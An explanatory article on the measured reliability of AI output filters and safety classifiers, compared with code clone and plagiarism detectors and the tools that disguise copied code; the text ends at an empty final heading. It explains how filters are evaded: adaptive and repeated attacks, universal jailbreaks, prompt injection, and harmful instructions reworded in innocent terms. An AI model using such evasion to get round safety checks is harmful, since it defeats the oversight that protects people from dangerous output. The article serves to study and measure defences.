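# How reliable are output filters on AI models, and what clone and plagiarism detection predict about them

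## What is an output filter, and how are its errors counted?

An output filter is a check outside an AI model that reads the model's text and lets it through, blocks it, or sends the request elsewhere. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own. The filter is usually a second program, often smaller than the model, that looks for something specific, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or a page copied from a novel.

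A flagged request is not always refused. It may instead go to another model, an arrangement known as a fallback. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, the request goes to Opus 5, which knows less about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the user still gets an answer, but a malicious user gets less help.

### Where a filter sits

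A filter can read the prompt, the output, or both. A prompt filter acts before the model writes anything, so a blocked prompt produces no output. But it has to judge from the question alone whether the answer will be harmful, and many questions about poisons have harmless answers. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, found that existing test sets are less consistent about which prompts are unsafe than about which responses are. The team suspects this is because some dataset makers want to block risky prompts, while others would let them through and trust the model to answer safely.

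A filter that reads only the output has no such guessing to do. Its weakness is that some answers are harmful only in the light of the question. A recipe that names nothing dangerous may be a recipe, or it may be something else if the user and the model have agreed on what the words stand for. An exchange classifier therefore reads the output together with the prompt that produced it. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate prompt and output filters with a single exchange classifier, hired testers found fewer than half as many serious flaws per query, at about 50 percent more computing cost. (They found 13 flaws in the old system and 2 in the new one, so the ratio is rough.)

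Chatbots show an answer while the model is still generating it, so a filter that waits for the whole answer either delays it or acts after the user has seen it. A streaming filter checks the text as it is generated. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a set level, the system stops the answer.

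A stopped answer can't resume, so a single mistaken score can cut off a long, harmless answer. Designers reduce this risk by relying on more than one token. The Qwen Team's streaming filter flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, and Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens when they train theirs. Working from partial text loses some accuracy. The Qwen Team's F1, a score that combines precision and recall (both defined below), was about two points lower than with the full answer. In nearly 86 percent of the unsafe answers in one test, the first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content. *SentGuard* (2026) takes a middle course by checking each finished sentence before releasing it to the user.

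The software around a filter matters as well. During a public test of the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the filter correctly flagged the model's output to one participant, but a bug in that software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, so the participant seemed to have beaten the system completely.

### Matching, classifying and judging

The simplest filter compares text with a list of known items, such as banned words or passages from protected books. Matching takes little compute, and anyone can see why the filter flagged a text, but it can't catch an item that isn't on the list.

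To build a trained classifier, developers collect thousands of texts, label each one as safe or unsafe, and train a model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy behind the labels. It runs fast, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Sharma and colleagues sped up this process by writing the rules down first and having a language model generate the training examples from them.

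The remaining option is to give a language model the written policy and the text, and ask whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way, and a developer can change what they block by editing the policy. They are slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. Many deployed systems therefore combine the methods. OpenAI uses fast classifiers to flag content in areas such as biology, which a reasoning model then examines. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a check on the guarded model's internal activity runs all the time and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier. This first check needs very little computing, and it can be set to flag content readily because its false alarms use only a little more computing and don't cause refusals.

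### Two errors and one threshold

Most filters give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the item if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of forbidden items that the filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the filter catches, which equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden.

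Suppose a filter reads 1,000 forbidden outputs and 1,000 permitted ones. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) measured realistic rates for their own trained classifier and for GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose language model that they prompted with the same policy. They set each threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5 or 10 percent of safe responses. The table assumes that each filter flags the full 5 or 10 percent.

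| Filter and threshold | Forbidden caught | Forbidden missed | Permitted flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard, higher threshold | 932 | 68 | 50 | 94.9% |
| Iris Content Guard, lower threshold | 975 | 25 | 100 | 90.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, higher threshold | 483 | 517 | 50 | 90.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, lower threshold | 870 | 130 | 100 | 89.7% |

Lowering the threshold on Iris catches 43 more forbidden outputs and blocks 50 more permitted ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what those 43 outputs were. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better filter, because no threshold setting reduces both.

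In the GLM rows, the filter looks respectable at the lower threshold but misses more than half of what it should catch at the higher one. A single accuracy figure at the default setting would have hidden this drop. Ovalle and colleagues attribute it to prompted models giving scores that cluster near 0 and 1. A wrongly flagged safe answer and a truly harmful one can both score near 1, so a threshold high enough to let the safe answer through also lets the harmful one through.

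Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision also depends on the share of outputs that are forbidden. Half of the outputs in the example are forbidden, but hardly any are in live traffic, so the same filter would have far lower precision there.

Companies often also publish the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a filter flags, rightly or wrongly. It is popular because nobody has to label anything to compute it. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05 percent of queries over a month. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the same figure the refusal rate on harmless queries. The flag rate differs from that rate because it also covers harmful queries, but the two are nearly equal if almost nobody asks for anything forbidden.

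Developers usually choose the threshold by fixing a tolerable level of false alarms and then catching as much as possible within it. Sharma and colleagues did this after a prototype tuned for robustness above all refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. This tradeoff continues after launch. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier it added to the model flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Qwen Team leaves part of the choice to whoever installs its filter, which has a middle label, "controversial", that a strict setting blocks and a loose setting lets through.

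All of these rates are measured against labels, and the labels are not very reliable. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label their training data, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. They also checked ten public test sets against their own policy, and two judge models both rejected the existing label in about 16 percent of cases. With labels of that quality, a difference of one or two percentage points between filters cannot mean much.

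### Attempts, attackers and tests

A miss rate is measured over a set of outputs. The bypass rate is the share of deliberate attempts that get forbidden content through. A low bypass rate can understate the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a filter stops each attempt with 99 percent probability, an attacker who makes 392 attempts has a 98 percent chance of getting through at least once.

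The figure of 392 in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes from a real case. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89 percent for one attack method and 31 percent for another. For the first method, the researchers had generated 392 responses to each prompt and judged the most promising one. For the second, they had generated only one response per prompt, so comparing the two rates gives very little evidence about which attack is better.

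The formula assumes that every target is equally easy to attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 percent on a single attempt and 80 percent over 25 attempts. If each task had a 57 percent success rate, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded. The average doesn't show that attacks succeeded often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

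Counting by attacker is also complicated because attackers talk to each other. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain. Once one person finds one, everyone who reads about it can use it, so what matters is how hard the first one is to find. Cunningham and colleagues give two relevant figures, the number of serious flaws per thousand queries and the hours a tester needed to find one. They chose the first as their main measure because testers had put more effort into some systems than into others.

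Measured attack success also depends on who the attacker is. Many published figures come from a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed, whereas an adaptive attacker watches how the detector behaves and changes the attempt accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. In CAISI's tests, success rose from 11 percent with the best existing attack to 81 percent with attacks that testers had developed for that particular model.

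*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a milder result, with the defences that looked strongest on fixed tests letting through up to 50 percent of adaptive attacks. The researchers ran the adaptive test on only 40 cases, which they had picked for being vulnerable, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Much of this evidence also concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and many of the defences were not output filters. Still, adaptive attacks got through more often than fixed ones in all of these studies, so a bypass rate from a fixed set, such as those for Iris Content Guard in the table, is best treated as a minimum.

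### From keyword lists to deployed classifiers

Web forums used lists of banned words long before language models existed. These lists match words rather than meaning, so they block a page about breast cancer and pass a politely phrased threat. Moderation services replaced the list with a trained classifier that returns a verdict on each text a developer sends. OpenAI offers such a service through its Moderation API and published a paper on the approach, with a test set, in 2022.

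Guard models, which came next, are language models that developers have retrained only to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard appeared in 2023, ShieldGemma and WildGuard in 2024, and Qwen3Guard in 2025, each with its own built-in list of harms. More recent ones, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of the prompt.

Most of these tools are optional for developers. Starting in 2025, Anthropic developed classifiers for the narrower purpose of keeping its own models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. By 2026 such checks were part of the product, with Anthropic running classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

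The public record on these deployed filters is thus short, and much of it comes from the companies that run them. Copy detection has a longer record. Software engineers look for duplicated code, universities for plagiarised essays, and video platforms for films uploaded without permission. Exact copies are easy to detect, but when someone has reworded, renamed or re-encoded a copy, the detector has to rely on whatever survived the change. A safety filter has the same task when harmful directions use innocent words in place of the names of the chemicals, a disguise that Anthropic encountered in its own testing. Unlike a copy, a harmful answer may have no original to compare it with, but in both cases the detector must recognise forbidden content whose surface features have changed, often because someone was trying to avoid detection.

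## How well do clone detectors recognise code that has been rewritten?

A code clone is a piece of code that is identical or similar to another piece. Programmers make clones whenever they copy and paste, and software teams look for them because a bug in the original is also in every copy. Code is useful for studying disguised copies because researchers can run the original and the rewritten version to check that they do the same thing. With an essay or a set of laboratory instructions, somebody has to judge whether the rewritten version still means the same thing.

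### Four types of clone

Researchers sort clones into four types. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, define the types by what a detector must be able to overlook. Take a function that adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

A Type 1 clone differs only in layout and comments:

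```
def total(prices):
    # add up the basket
    s = 0

    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

A Type 2 clone may also have different names and constants:

```
def add_weights(weights):
    result = 0
    for w in weights:
        result = result + w
    return result
```

In a Type 3 clone, somebody has added, removed or changed whole statements. This one leaves out refunds:

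```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code. This one has no loop, and adds the first price to the total of the rest:

```
def total(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return prices[0] + total(prices[1:])
```

Only the first two types have sharp definitions. Svajlenko and Roy point out that researchers disagree about how much a Type 3 clone can change before it stops being a clone, and about whether two different sorting algorithms make a Type 4 pair. Types 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for disguise, because someone who wants to hide a copy has no reason to stop at Type 2. Detectors also have to approximate for these types, since no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

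### What each kind of detector compares

A token detector breaks code into its smallest units, such as names, numbers and operators, and compares those. It discards comments and spacing, so Type 1 clones become identical. If it also replaces every name and constant with a placeholder, Type 2 clones become identical too, but so do some unrelated functions with the same structure. *SourcererCC* (2015), which introduced a token detector of the same name, cites precision of only 60 to 72 percent for CCFinder, a tool that uses placeholders. Partly for this reason, the SourcererCC tool keeps the original names. It reports a pair when the two pieces of code are at least 70 percent similar.

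A tree detector parses code into a tree that shows how its statements and expressions nest. Renaming a variable changes a label in the tree but not its shape, while replacing one kind of loop with another changes the shape. A graph detector records which statements can run after which, or which statements use the results of others. Two loops that run the same steps in the same order can therefore have the same graph even if their trees differ.

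*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) analyses how 15 small rewrites affect these representations. Token comparison withstood only renaming and the reordering of independent statements. Graphs withstood more, such as writing `i = i + 1` for `i++`. Inserting junk code or splitting a declaration in two badly disturbed all of the representations.

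Learned detectors are neural networks trained on pairs of code fragments labelled as clones or non-clones. They take tokens (CodeBERT), trees (ASTNN) or graphs (FA-AST) as input. The input format removes some differences between fragments. Like a trained safety classifier, the detector learns from its examples, so it ignores the kinds of differences that appeared between clones in the training pairs, without anyone specifying them.

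A prompted detector is a general-purpose language model that is given two pieces of code and asked whether they perform a similar task. It has no built-in list of harmless differences, so the differences it ignores depend on its general training and the wording of the question.

### Scores on unaltered code

The older tools did very well until the copies had changed substantially. *SourcererCC* compared five of them on BigCloneBench, a collection of about eight million pairs of Java methods from open-source projects. The table gives recall, the percentage of labelled clones that each tool found. The similarity bands do not count differences in layout, comments, names and constants.

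| Tool | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3, 90–100% similar | Type 3, 70–90% | Type 3, 50–70% | Type 3 or 4, below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourcererCC | 100 | 98 | 93 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| NiCad | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| CCFinderX | 100 | 93 | 62 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| iClones | 100 | 82 | 82 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Deckard | 60 | 58 | 62 | 31 | 12 | 1 |

NiCad's recall falls from 95 percent to 1 percent between neighbouring similarity bands. This drop would not have shown up in an easier test. In the same study, SourcererCC had perfect recall on 112,500 artificial clones with a single edit each, but it found only 48 percent of real clones from different projects that were 70 to 90 percent similar.

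Machine learning helped detectors find clones with less similar code, but detection still drops sharply below a certain level of similarity. *Oreo* (2018) presented a learned detector that found 30 percent of the clones in the 50 to 70 percent similarity band, but only 0.7 percent of those below it. The detector did match an insertion sort with a bubble sort, a textbook Type 4 pair, but its developers put this down to chance because both functions happened to contain nested loops.

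Later detectors based on machine learning had far better reported results, often with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 90 out of 100. There are two reasons to distrust many of those scores.

BigCloneBench has bad labels. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, traced the problem to how the dataset was built. Its makers chose 43 tasks, such as copying a file, and asked judges whether individual methods performed each task, even as a minor step. Software then paired all the methods that had passed for the same task and labelled every pair a clone, and nobody checked the pairs. In one pair, both methods supposedly transpose a matrix, but one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

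Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from the lowest similarity band, which holds about 95 percent of the labelled clones. They estimate that 93.9 percent of the pairs in this band are not clones, if a clone must share the main purpose of the original. They initially disagreed about 42 of the pairs they examined, but even if all 42 are counted as clones, 84.4 percent are still mislabelled. They estimate that this mislabelling could affect results in 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed.

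So the zeros in the last column of the table are weaker evidence against the tools than they seem, because most of the pairs the tools missed there were probably not clones. The columns for Types 1 and 2 are more reliable, because those pairs are near-identical. High scores from learned detectors are harder to trust. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite a 2022 study in which a simple linear model did well on BigCloneBench just by matching the names in the code.

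Bad labels would also explain why five prompted models did much worse on BigCloneBench than on CodeNet, a collection of answers to programming problems. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on both datasets, which the researchers had matched for textual similarity. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 94.3 on CodeNet. On BigCloneBench, a model loses marks when it correctly classifies two methods as having different purposes.

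The other reason is that most studies split their pairs at random, so a detector trained on functions that compute Fibonacci numbers is tested on more of them. In *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) instead withheld whole tasks from training. Three learned detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another were between 48.7 and 52.1 percent accurate, which is no better than guessing because half of the test pairs were clones. When one task at a time was withheld within BigCloneBench, the detectors did better, with average accuracies of 82, 71 and 56 percent.

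Prompted models lost only about 3 points of F1 when their examples came from a different task, though they started much lower, between 63 and 70. Both results rely partly on BigCloneBench labels, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful. But label errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop to chance level in detectors that had previously scored above 93 on BigCloneBench. Safety classifiers face the same difficulty when a request concerns a hazard missing from their training examples.

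### The same programs, rewritten

These tests don't isolate the effect of disguising code, because they also change the task or the dataset. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) kept the pairs and labels fixed and changed only how the code was written. They assembled 51 operators, each a small rewrite that preserves the code's behaviour. Nine change names and constants, for example by writing 5 as 2 + 3. Another 20 change statements, for example by turning `a < b` into `b > a`. The other 22 change loops and branches, for example by inserting a branch that never runs. No operator replaces one algorithm with another or changes which library functions a program calls, so a determined programmer could disguise code much more thoroughly than these operators do.

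The team tested 14 detectors on three datasets, BigCloneBench, Google Code Jam (Java solutions to contest problems) and OJClone (C solutions to 104 exercises). In the last two, a pair counts as a clone if both programs solve the same problem, which is a much sounder basis for labelling than BigCloneBench's. The team ran 1,165 of the contest programs before and after rewriting, on a total of 5,282 inputs, and found no difference in behaviour. The BigCloneBench methods are fragments that cannot run alone, so the team could check only that the rewritten code was syntactically valid.

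The researchers rewrote only one program in each pair. The two programs were usually different solutions already, which makes the task harder than matching a disguised copy with its original. But it is also closer to what a safety filter does, because a harmful answer may not be a copy of anything.

Ten of the detectors were learned and four were prompted. In 25 cases, a learned detector started with an F1 above 90 on one of the datasets. In 21 of them, its F1 fell by at least 10 points after the researchers applied all 51 operators together. The next table shows recall before and after for CodeBERT and the prompted models.

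| Detector | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (learned) | 94.55 → 69.72 | 92.78 → 16.01 | 99.55 → 53.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (prompted) | 42.75 → 35.11 | 100.00 → 75.76 | 99.46 → 97.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (prompted) | 27.00 → 27.00 | 98.50 → 63.50 | 89.00 → 85.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (prompted) | 17.60 → 8.00 | 97.00 → 40.40 | 93.24 → 70.29 |
| Jev (prompted) | 26.00 → 24.50 | 99.50 → 85.50 | 88.00 → 86.00 |

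CodeBERT's miss rate on Google Code Jam rose from 7 percent to 84 percent. The prompted models were more robust on this contest code, especially Jev, which returns a score instead of a written answer. Still, the miss rate of GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to the family of open models from which OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard filters, rose from 1.5 percent to 36.5 percent. It also labelled 10 percent of the non-clones as clones, up from none. The low starting figures on BigCloneBench are expected given its labels, and a small change from such a low start is weak evidence about robustness.

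CodeBERT misses some rewritten clones because it accepts only a limited length of code. Rewriting usually makes programs longer, and whatever exceeds the limit is cut off. Xu and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by comparing inputs that had grown by similar amounts. Among Google Code Jam clones that CodeBERT had originally recognised, it no longer recognised 15.8 percent of those that exceeded the limit after rewriting and 8.8 percent of those that still fitted. Cutting off code therefore adds to the errors, but many occur without it.

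The kind of rewrite mattered more than the number of edits. Reordering statements or operands changed F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 evaluations of learned detectors. Adding redundant code lowered F1 far more. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT lost 74 points, compared with 0.1 for reordering. Two operators that inserted different kinds of useless code made about the same number of edits and lengthened the programs by the same factor, yet the median loss was 70 points for one and 48 for the other. CodeBERT had recognised 21 clone pairs containing one particular program, but it rejected all of them after the researchers renamed just 15 variables and other identifiers in that program.

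Even two similar rewrites can cause different mistakes. Xu and colleagues turned `for` loops into `while` loops in one test and into `do-while` loops in another, at the same places in the same programs. CodeBERT's F1 score fell by about one point in each test. But of the code pairs that it newly misclassified in at least one test, only 38 percent were misclassified in both. Fixing the failures from the first test would therefore have left many from the second.

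### What a single score hides

A detector's rank on unaltered code was a poor guide to its robustness. On OJClone, CodeBERT started with an F1 of 99.70 and xASTNN, a tree-based detector, with 99.25. After the code was rewritten, CodeBERT scored 52.93 and xASTNN 90.35. Input format does not fully explain robustness either. GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data through a program, lost less than CodeBERT on two datasets and more on the third.

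A detector can also keep its recall high by flagging almost every pair as a clone. After the code in BigCloneBench was rewritten, ASTNN's recall rose from 94.1 to 99.8 percent, but it also flagged 98.6 percent of the non-clones, so it was no longer telling the two classes apart. Its F1 still fell only to 88.6, because about four-fifths of the pairs in the test were labelled clones. A program that answered "clone" every time would also have had an F1 of about 88.6.

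When a detector starts missing clones, lowering its threshold helps only if clones still tend to score higher than non-clones. A common measure of this is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen clone scores above a randomly chosen non-clone. An AUC of 50 percent means the scores are no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Xu and colleagues had usable scores from eight learned detectors on Google Code Jam. For seven of them, AUC fell from at least 95.9 percent to between 36.6 and 57.3 percent. F1 for these seven reached only 33 to 35, even when the researchers chose the best threshold using the correct answers, which nobody running a detector would have. The best result for DSFM, one of the tree detectors, was about what it would have got by calling every pair a clone.

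Jev's results are more encouraging. Its AUC on Google Code Jam stayed at 98.6 percent, and using the best threshold raised its F1 from 91.4 to 95.5, recovering about half of the loss. On OJClone, the best threshold raised its F1 to 98.3, higher than its score at the normal threshold before any rewriting.

A high AUC does not guarantee that changing the threshold will restore F1. ASTNN kept an AUC of 98.1 percent on OJClone, but its F1 fell from 97.2 to 73.8, and the best threshold raised it only to 76.9. Roughly 93 percent of the pairs in OJClone are not clones, so even a small false positive rate produces enough false alarms to lower precision sharply. Forbidden outputs are even rarer in live traffic to an AI model than clones are in OJClone.

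### Rewrites aimed at a detector

Xu and colleagues applied their operators "without consulting detector predictions", in a fixed order and with some random choices. When they repeated the process with different random choices, the standard deviation in the size of the loss was at most 2.8 points for each learned detector they evaluated in full. Their figures therefore measure the effect of blind rewriting, whereas an adaptive attacker would keep only the versions that the detector missed.

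The 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how much this adds, though its detectors are now old. They applied their 15 rewrites to OJClone in several ways, including at random and with reinforcement learning. In the second method, a program learned by trial and error which rewrites would fool TextLSTM, a simple learned detector that treats code as text. The table shows F1 for TextLSTM and two other detectors, ASTNN and TBCCD.

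| Detector | Unaltered code | Random rewriting | Rewriting guided by a detector | Guided rewriting, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextLSTM | 99.1 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.1 |
| ASTNN | 97.7 | 70.1 | 53.0 | 86.7 |
| TBCCD | 99.0 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 87.2 |

TextLSTM's score fell by 49 points with guidance and by 11 without it. Guidance also made the attack more effective against ASTNN, which had played no part in the search, but it made little difference against TBCCD. A cruder search that only maximised the textual difference from the original lowered TBCCD's score further, to 73.9. An attacker who practises on one detector can therefore do better against another, but not reliably.

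The older tools did worst. SourcererCC found less than 1 percent of the rewritten copies, regardless of how Zhang and colleagues chose the rewrites, although an earlier study had put its recall on unaltered OJClone at 74 percent. Deckard found about 10 percent of the rewritten copies, but rewriting doesn't explain its low recall, because it had found only 5 percent of the clones in unaltered OJClone.

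The last column of the table shows how the learned detectors did after the researchers added rewritten programs to the training data. TextLSTM and ASTNN recovered most of what they had lost and stayed as accurate on unaltered code. But the test favoured the detectors. The new training examples came from the same 15 operators as the test examples, and the researchers produced the guided rewrites before the retraining, without letting the search adapt to the retrained detectors.

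## What happened when people began to disguise copied code automatically?

Sağlam and Schmid (2025) point out in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* that people who build clone detectors rarely plan for anyone trying to fool them, because most clones are innocent. People who build plagiarism detectors for programming courses have always had to plan for this, because a student who hands in somebody else's program has a reason to change it first. Since 2020, software has been able to make those changes automatically. Researchers have since built defences, tested them against new disguises and built more defences, whereas the retraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues stopped after one round.

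### Fingerprints and tiles

The two most widely used detectors are MOSS and JPlag. MOSS is a free web service by the computer scientist Alex Aiken. It first removes whatever a copier can change without effort, deleting spaces and comments and giving every variable the same name. It then reduces each program to a small set of numbers, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, call fingerprints. Their 2003 paper explains the method with a line from a song:

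1. Remove spaces, punctuation and capitals, so that "A do run run run, a do run run" becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun".
2. List every run of five consecutive letters (adoru, dorun, orunr and so on). There are 17.
3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same letters. In the example the numbers begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50.
4. Slide a window along the list, four numbers at a time, and keep the smallest number in each window. Neighbouring windows often share their smallest number, so only five fingerprints remain: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

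The last step is called winnowing. The choice in each window depends only on the numbers in that window, so two texts that share a long enough passage also share a fingerprint, wherever the passage appears. With runs of k letters and windows of w numbers, the passage must be at least w + k − 1 letters long to guarantee this, which is eight here. Winnowing ignores matches shorter than k letters. Keeping every fourth number would be simpler, but one extra letter at the start of a copy would shift all the positions, and the copy might then share no fingerprints with the original.

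JPlag turns a program into a list of tokens that describe its structure. For example, `count++;` becomes "assign", and a function call becomes "apply". JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that two programs have in common, marks it as used, and repeats the search on what is left. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) compares this to covering one program with tiles cut from the other. If the programs have A and B tokens, and the tiles cover C tokens in each, the similarity is 2C / (A + B).

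### The shortest match that counts

Both tools ignore short matches, because any two programs in the same language share plenty of them. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, use a small example to explain why this creates a weakness. The original program has a `for` loop:

```
printRoots(int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        d++;
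        println(d);
    }
}
```

The disguised copy has a `while` loop and does part of the arithmetic inside the print statement:

```
printRoots(int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        println(++d);
        i++;
    }
}
```

Both print the same numbers. Each has 11 tokens:

- **Original:** method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign, variable, apply, assign, apply, loop end, method end
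- **Copy:** method start, variable, variable, loop start, variable, apply, apply, assign, assign, loop end, method end

The similarity depends on the shortest match that JPlag's method is allowed to count:

| Shortest match counted | Tokens covered, out of 11 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 11 | 100% |
| 2 tokens | 7 | 64% |
| 3 tokens | 3 | 27% |
| 4 tokens or more | 0 | 0% |

If single tokens count as matches, the copy matches its original perfectly, but so would any program with the same 11 tokens in a different order. Raising the minimum match length removes these false alarms, but it also lets a copier avoid detection by breaking every match into pieces shorter than the minimum. (Maisch and colleagues give a match of 0 percent for a minimum of three because they compare the programs line by line. JPlag's method would still find the run "variable, loop start, variable", which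 appears at different positions in the two programs.) The original JPlag required nine tokens, so two small edits would have hidden this copy completely.

### The effort assumption

For years this weakness mattered little, because breaking up every match by hand is slow work. Prechelt and colleagues posted 12 student programs on the web and asked volunteers to disguise them. The middle 80 percent of the volunteers took between 7 and 40 minutes. JPlag reliably detected more than 90 percent of the 77 copies in the study, most of which came from these volunteers. It did worse on very short programs. In an exercise with solutions averaging 43 lines, it found four of the six copied pairs and wrongly flagged about seven others, a precision of 36 percent.

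Teachers came to rely on the assumption that disguising copied code well enough to evade detection takes at least as much work and skill as doing the assignment. Mike Joy, co-author of a detector called Sherlock, said that students who could evade such tools "can program to a good standard already". Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020), in *Mossad*, quote this remark and then present a program that disguises copied code automatically, so that students don't need this skill.

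A program called Mossad disguises copied code by inserting lines that do nothing. One extra token changes the fingerprint of every run of tokens it interrupts, so a few well-placed lines can destroy most of the matches. After each insertion, Mossad compiles the copy and keeps the new line only if the compiled result is unchanged, so the disguised code still works. It then submits the copy to MOSS and keeps inserting lines until the similarity score falls below a target.

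Devore-McDonald and Berger set a target similarity score of 25 percent because the teachers they surveyed became suspicious at about 30 percent on average. They used Mossad to disguise five programs from each of three C assignments. The disguised copies averaged 15.4 percent on MOSS, and none scored above 24 percent. The 250 most similar pairs of ordinary student programs in each assignment averaged 26.2 percent. A typical pair would score lower, but teachers start at the top of the list, and the disguised copies were far from the top. Mossad usually finished within five minutes. It could make 30 different copies of one program, and most of them also looked unrelated to each other.

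The disguise also worked on detectors that Mossad had not used. No pair with a disguised copy scored above 38 percent on Fett, which compares syntax trees. Sherlock gave one such pair 61 percent, but the average was 6 percent. Devore-McDonald and Berger also tried SourcererCC, the clone detector from the previous section. It reported the copies as near-matches, along with nearly every other program in the class.

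Human graders did no better. Thirty doctoral students who were training as teaching assistants each had 20 minutes to grade ten programs, some of them disguised. None reported anything suspicious, and they rated the disguised code about as readable as the rest. Ordinary obfuscation software produced obviously strange code, and about a quarter of its output still scored between 40 and 98 percent on MOSS. However, the graders had little time and no access to the MOSS scores, so their results are evidence about routine grading rather than careful investigation.

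Repeated access to MOSS helped Mossad less than one might expect. Two simpler versions that never used MOSS while running produced copies with average scores of 16.7 and 19.6 percent. They fell short of the full version mainly in making many copies of the same program. Most of Mossad's success came from knowing roughly how long a match MOSS needs, which Devore-McDonald and Berger had already worked out. Hiding a detector's scores would therefore not have been enough to protect it.

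The assumption about effort relied on each disguise being separate work. Once someone has written a tool like Mossad, the next student needs only a copy and a few minutes, just as other people can reuse a universal jailbreak.

### How far other rewrites go

Copied code can also be disguised without inserting anything. In *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021), Cheers, Lin and Smith tested 11 detectors on Java programs that they had rewritten automatically in 14 ways, such as reordering statements and replacing one kind of loop with another. Five of the detectors, including JPlag, were existing tools, and the researchers wrote the other six.

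Applying all 14 kinds of rewrite wherever possible, about 212 changes per program, lowered every detector's average similarity score to about 60 percent or less. JPlag was among the most robust detectors. Applying a random selection of the 14 usually lowered scores much less, except in tools that compare raw text.

Cheers and colleagues warn that the most heavily rewritten copies could escape notice. Still, 60 percent is far above the scores of copies disguised by Mossad, which made much simpler edits. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different languages and programs, but the scores probably differ because Mossad placed its edits to break matches, while these rewrites were not aimed at any detector.

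### Undoing the disguise

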